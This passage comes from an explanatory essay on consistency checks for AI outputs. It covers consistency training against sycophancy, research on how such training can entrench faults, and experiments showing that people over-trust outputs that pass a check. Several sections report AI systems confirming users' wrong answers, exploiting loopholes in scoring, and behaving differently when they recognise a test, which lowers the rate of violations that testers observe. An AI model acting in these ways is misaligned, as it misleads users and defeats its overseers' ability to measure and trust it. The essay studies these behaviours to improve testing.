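*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a condition for such methods to work. It defines coherence as the joint probability a model assigns to its own answers. It shows that maximising coherence together with fit to some labelled examples improves accuracy if the model's initial assumptions are close to how the data arise. If those assumptions are mistaken, improvement is not guaranteed, and the most coherent set of answers may contain the same mistakes.

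Later tests confirm that this matters in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several label-free methods on pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. Each pair came with a note that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by no more than five points, and a change of tense by no more than two, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model.

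In another test, the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. Canavan and colleagues replaced Wen and colleagues' method with one that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, so the original might do somewhat better. No method they tried was reliable across all their tests.

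An expert needs labels to see when a method has found political leaning instead of truth, because answers based on either are equally free of contradictions.

### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a different one, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two methods to reduce it in five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the simpler method, which another group had introduced, the model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add a remark such as "I like answer A" to the question and train the model to give its original answer. In the other method, they train the model so that its internal activations on the altered question match those on the plain one.

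Both methods made the models less likely to pick a wrong answer that the user had suggested. With the activation method, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer on 64% of questions, up from 49%. Accuracy on plain questions did not fall, and the simpler method raised it by about two standard errors for two larger models. Training on answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, usually gave worse results than training on the model's own answers.

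These gains help people who mention their opinion when they ask a question. But the training pulls the model's answer to the altered question towards its answer to the plain one, whether the plain answer is right or wrong. Irpan and colleagues distinguish their approach from an earlier one that does not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 plain questions correctly, and a tester asks each question again with a remark favouring a different answer. Before the model is trained to ignore such remarks, it keeps 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so the odds that an answer is right rise by a factor of 1.6 if the model keeps it. If the training works perfectly, the model keeps all 1,000 answers. It is then more accurate on questions with a misleading remark and no less accurate on plain ones, but the tester can no longer use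 the remark to find its 400 wrong answers.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later extended the method to other parts of the network in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained models to keep either their attention patterns or another set of internal activations the same. Averaged over five models, both versions reduced sycophancy substantially more than the simpler method of Irpan and colleagues did. But the simpler method did better on another problem, which is that some models produce text resembling distress when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. It almost eliminated this in the model tested, while all three methods that work on internal activations made it worse.

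Consistency training can also reinforce an existing fault. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained faults into 108 models and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. The activation method of Irpan and colleagues increased the rate of confirming wrong answers by an average of 18.8 percentage points, and the simpler method increased it by 10.0 points.

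The same two methods reduced another fault, exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that the loopholes varied widely between outputs, while the sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. If so, training for consistency would remove the loophole exploitation but strengthen the sycophancy.

Africa and Mani's results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually answered plain questions well and so provided good examples to copy. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even without a misleading remark. The harm also nearly disappeared in models with ordinary instruction training. Across two sizes of Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-trained versions.

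Some of the seven methods generate several outputs and train the model on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that this selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring outputs are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. But in most of their experiments the score had little relation to the fault, so selection can't explain large changes there. Africa and Mani attribute most of the effects to training the models on their own outputs, whose style and content differ from the earlier training data.

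Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for much wider use of consistency training, accept that it needs an anchor. They propose to maximise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, E[\phi],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ measures how well the model does on correct examples or some other outside standard, and $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. Without $L$, a model that gave the same empty answer to every question could get a perfect score on many rules. With it, training has a reason to prefer consistent answers that are also right, at least on questions similar to those that $L$ covers. On questions that nobody can mark, the consistency term may still reward stable errors.

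### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also pass because it behaves differently during a test. Language models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, for example because the question resembles a public benchmark or comes in an unusually tidy format. This difference in behavior can occur without any intention to deceive. If a model sees a question and its negation in the same conversation, it can easily make the two probabilities add up to one, even if it would have given inconsistent answers in separate conversations. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues asked the models each question on its own.

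Suppose a system breaks a rule in a share $p$ of ordinary cases, but recognises a share $g$ of the tests and always passes those. The tester will then see violations in only

$$p\,(1-g)$$

of her tests. If $p$ is 5% and $g$ is 80%, she sees 1%. With the same $g$, 300 tests without a violation, which by the rule of three normally limit the rate to about 1%, are compatible with a rate of up to 5% in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would narrow the estimate for tests but would not reveal $g$.

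Consistency checks have an advantage here because they need no labels. With users' permission, a tester can take real requests, alter them slightly, and submit the original and altered versions separately. If the system breaks the consistency rule more often on these requests than on the prepared tests, the prepared tests were too easy or too easy to recognise.

### Held-out and freshly generated checks

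One remedy is to withhold some checks from the developer. The forecasting experiment suggests that this can work. If the developer corrects the forecasts for negation and paraphrase, the tester can then use the conditional check to see whether the forecasts have become more consistent in general or only on those two rules.

The tester has to hold out a different kind of check as well as different questions. New paraphrases will show whether a model has memorised the old ones, but detecting a model that always picks the first option requires a different check, such as shuffling the options.

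A held-out check also becomes less informative with repeated use. If a developer tries 20 versions of a system, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Even a developer who learns only which version passed has used the check to select a version. The tester should run the check once, on the version the developer has already chosen, or replace it after each round.

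Computers can easily generate replacement checks. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote related questions from existing ones, and another call to a language model rejected any that didn't fit the rule. The researchers also produced 3,000 checks on events due by or in 2028, whose outcomes no model can have seen. But a developer can still train on published checks, so the ability to make new ones is more useful than any fixed set. Someone has to inspect the new checks for faults that would cause false alarms.

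For training, Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random or having an opposing program look for ones the forecaster is likely to fail. Either method would make it harder for the forecaster to learn a few rules and ignore the rest. But the opposing program can only find inconsistencies, so a forecaster that passes its checks may be consistent and still wrong about the world. For example, the program that treats every basic question as a coin toss would pass any new check based on the rules of probability.

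Only evidence from outside the check can show how often it misses errors after a system has been trained on it. Africa and Mani recommend testing for faults both before and after consistency training, and a check's error rates should be measured at both points too. If experts identify 40 wrong outputs from the new version and 36 of them pass, the check now misses about 90% of errors, whatever it missed before. Until that rate has been measured, an expert who knows that the developer trained the system on the check should give a pass almost no weight. She should still take a fail seriously, because breaking a valid rule implies an error however the system was trained.

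## How people respond to a passed check

Error rates tell an expert how much weight a pass deserves, but people who see that an output has passed may give it more. False reassurance is a rise in confidence after a pass that is larger than the pass justifies. Suppose a pass has a likelihood ratio $L$ and moves a person's odds that an output is right from $O_0$ to $O_1$. The pass justifies multiplying her odds by $L$, so she overshoots by a factor of

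$$F = \frac{O_1/O_0}{L}.$$

For the check from the labelled sample, a pass should multiply an expert's odds by about 2.4 ($L$), which raises her confidence from 80% to 90.5%. If a pass makes her 97% sure, her odds have risen from 4:1 to about 32:1, which is about 3.4 times the odds that the pass justifies ($F$).

Most experiments record whether people accept an output, not how sure they are. Relying on a pass can be justified even if people then accept more wrong outputs, as in the earlier example where reviewing only the failed outputs let some errors through but saved money. But if a pass has a likelihood ratio of one, any extra wrong outputs people accept because of it result from false reassurance.

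People also rely too much on automated advice that nobody has checked. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey as finding that people are especially likely to skip their own verification under cognitive load. To separate this general over-reliance from false reassurance from a passed check, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same outputs without the check result.

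### Agreement that carried no information

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design. In it, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs, from its written specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half the participants also saw the two separate ones, which showed them the result of a simple consistency check.

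The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of one.

| Separate verdicts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed, shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

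When the verdicts agreed, participants who weren't told so accepted 62.5% of the wrong advice. Showing them the agreement falsely reassured them, raising acceptance by 12.5 percentage points. Showing them a disagreement changed almost nothing. When most outputs pass an informative check, a failure usually warrants a larger response than a pass.

False reassurance still raised the participants' accuracy on cars where the verdicts agreed, from 62.5% to about 66%, because they followed the AI more and it was right more often than they were. At the same acceptance rates, their accuracy would have fallen if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. An organisation that measures only the accuracy of final decisions could therefore conclude that a check display helps people spot errors, even though it makes them miss more of them.

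Participants could not have known that the agreement was uninformative. In ordinary use, agreement often carries some information, so it was reasonable to consider it. The experiment shows that people act on agreement without knowing how informative it is, but it does not show how they would treat a check whose error rates they knew. The experiment also included only eight cars for which the verdicts agreed on wrong advice.

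People may not learn how useful a check is from experience either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted to the quality of a model's advice only if they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that was always wrong was as persuasive as one that was always right. An analyst who sees hundreds of passes but never learns which outputs were wrong may have the same problem.

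### Contradictions that people can see

Disagreement had more effect when people could read the contradiction for themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta that was right half the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

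Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. They could see the contradictions on the screen. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and all of them came from three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports a similar pattern from another experiment, with 62% agreement for inconsistent responses and 75% overall.

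Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested what happens when a model gives several answers. They asked 252 people in the United States and Britain which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. The right passages named the United Kingdom and the wrong ones Germany. The table covers people whose first answer differed from that of the AI, or of most of its passages, and pools the groups that saw two or three matching passages:

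| First answer | Passages shown | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One, right | 11 of 12 |
| Wrong | Two or three, all right | 25 of 26 |
| Wrong | Three, two of them right | 27 of 38 |
| Right | One, wrong | 3 of 3 |
| Right | Two or three, all wrong | 15 of 16 |
| Right | Three, two of them wrong | 11 of 16 |

People almost always followed the AI's passages, whether they saw one or several that matched. The experiment is therefore evidence of general reliance on the AI, and agreement between passages could hardly have increased that reliance.

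Showing a conflict had a benefit and a drawback. When most passages were wrong, five of 16 people kept their right answer, compared with one of 16 when all were wrong. When most were right, 11 of 38 people rejected the right answer, compared with one of 26 when all were right. By Fisher's exact test, a benefit this large could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.17$), while the drawback is harder to attribute to chance ($p \approx 0.02$). One question isn't enough to tell how the two compare in general.

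Two conflicting passages also improved people's comprehension of the text, but three did not. Some people who saw three passages counted how many supported each answer. One was confident that the answer was Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages".

People sometimes take disagreement between a system's responses as a good sign. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found no significant change in how people rated a system when it displayed several responses at once. In interviews, some participants used the similarity between responses to verify them, while others took differences as a sign of broad knowledge, especially when they had asked for advice.

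### Physicians who checked the citations

All these participants were lay people, and an expert can use her own knowledge to question an answer that has passed a check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers of an AI system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines or a textbook. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

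If a physician judged that at least one passage supported the answer, the answer had in effect passed a citation check. The results below are for cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| Physician's judgment | CORA right: physician adopted its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A citation supports the answer | 93 of 121 | 8 of 23 |
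| No citation supports it | 17 of 50 | 23 of 25 |

Physicians who saw no support for the wrong advice resisted nearly all of it, so they were not simply deferring to a machine. When they saw support, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues consider this a key safety risk.

However, the citation check was informative, so these figures do not show that the physicians gave the citations too much weight. On 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in the citations and 65.8% of the time when they did not. A pass therefore multiplied the odds that CORA was right by about 1.9.

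CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases with perceived support in the table, so a physician who always followed it in those cases would have been right 84% of the time. The actual physicians were right in 101, or 70%. If accuracy is all that matters, they deferred too little. They may have had good reason to be cautious, since they didn't know how accurate CORA was and a wrong treatment can do more harm than a missed improvement. CORA may also do worse in a clinic, because the study used only questions for which the system classified its evidence as sufficient.

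The study can't show that the citations changed the physicians' minds, either. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those whom the answer had already convinced may have read the passages more generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems, as well as the small number of cases with wrong advice.

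*VArify* (2026) cites an earlier study of other experts, who specialize in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items. The study found that even these specialists could over-trust wrong AI outputs that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Neither result shows how programmers, lawyers or financial analysts would respond to a check on their own work.

No participant in these experiments saw only a message that a check had passed. Such a message might persuade people more than two matching verdicts, because it sounds like an official approval, or less, because they can't see what it is based on. The used-car experiment makes it likely that lay people will accept more wrong outputs after a pass, but the 12.5-point figure should not be applied to other displays or to experts.

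### Why a pass might reassure too much

A person may read a narrow pass as a general one, such as by taking "the answers agree" to mean "the answer is right". The used-car buyers behaved as if they had made this mistake. Chanda and colleagues suspect something similar in physicians, who may have seen a passage about the right disease and treated it as proof of the answer. But the physicians had instructions, repeated above every rating, to judge the support separately from whether the answer was right. They may have understood what they were checking and still used the passage's topic as a reasonable clue. To find out whether people misread a pass, researchers would have to ask them what they think it means.

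A pass could also lead people to do less checking of their own. When Theta added an explanation to a wrong answer, the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. Even when Theta provided links to its sources, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

In the same experiment, sources also made people more confident, but participants spent about half a minute longer on wrong answers with sources than on wrong answers given alone. A reassuring feature may therefore increase checking if it gives people something to check. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may verify a chatbot's answers out of routine, however much they trust it. If so, a pass might raise their confidence without changing how much they check.

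People who check a chatbot's answers more often don't necessarily check them better. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some then used the chatbot to verify its own answers.

Finally, people may see only the checks that an output passed. Suppose a developer runs five independent checks like the one from the labelled sample and displays only the passes. A wrong output will pass at least one of them 92% of the time, since $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$. A reader who sees one pass and doesn't know about the other four checks may multiply her odds that the output is correct by 2.4, but passing at least one of the five justifies a factor of less than 1.1.

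Some people notice when a reassuring feature is missing. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it came without sources. But they had seen sources beside other answers, and someone who has never seen a list of all the checks cannot make that comparison. Showing the failures might not be enough either, since showing the disagreements did not change the used-car buyers' decisions.

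### Ways of reporting a result

The word "passed" alone is quick to read, but it leaves the reader to guess what the check tested and how often wrong outputs pass it. For the check from the labelled sample, a fuller message might be: "The system gave the same answer to five rewordings. Of 168 earlier answers that passed this check, 16 were wrong. The check missed 16 of 40 errors." The second sentence matters most for a decision. If the message gave only the 40% of errors that the check missed, a reader could easily mistake that figure for the chance that this answer is wrong, which is 9.5%.

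None of these experiments tested a message of this kind, and related ones had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested 400 people, who saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but people generally did not get better at relying on the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a display that matched each claim in an AI answer to its evidence. They reported less trust in the model but did not rely on it significantly less.

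Mishra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people got better at telling right advice from wrong when the display showed how likely the advice was to be right, where the system tended to make mistakes, or how uncertain it was about the case. This favours telling people the risk that the advice is still wrong after a passed check, rather than only telling them what agreed in the check.

The fullest comparison of time spent comes from Theta's answers, although Theta's formats are not check results. The table averages this time over both right and wrong answers.

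| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 82 seconds |

Showing sources made people reject fewer right answers and accept fewer wrong ones, but added about 20 seconds per question. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which people can't count on elsewhere. Adding an explanation to the sources made people reject even fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones, so the better format depends on how accurate the system is. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, sources alone would lead to more right decisions when the system is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would do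 better above that. With a system that is right 90% of the time, people would make the right decision 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with an explanation added. Both are well below the 90% they would get by accepting everything, because they rejected so many right answers.

Conflicting outputs take longer to read and, as Lee and colleagues found, can lead people to reject right answers. A gentler version is to show people AI-written arguments for both possible answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw such arguments were more accurate when the AI's own guess was wrong, but only in an exploratory analysis. Another is to let people ask for a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that this can reduce over-reliance on an AI without making people reject more of its right answers. The second opinions in that experiment had to agree with the AI fairly often.

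Another option is to report only failures. Mishra and colleagues suggest a version of this for their display, so that agreement can't persuade anyone, but they have not tested it. Users would probably learn that silence means a pass. They might then make what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of omission, missing problems because an aid did not flag them.

An organisation can compare formats by showing its own staff the same outputs, some of them wrong, with no check result, a bare pass or the fuller message, assigned at random. For each format, it would record how many wrong outputs people accept, how many right ones they reject and how long they take. It would need about 210 decisions on wrong outputs for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 62.5% to 75%, as in the used-car experiment. It would need more if the same few people made many of the decisions.
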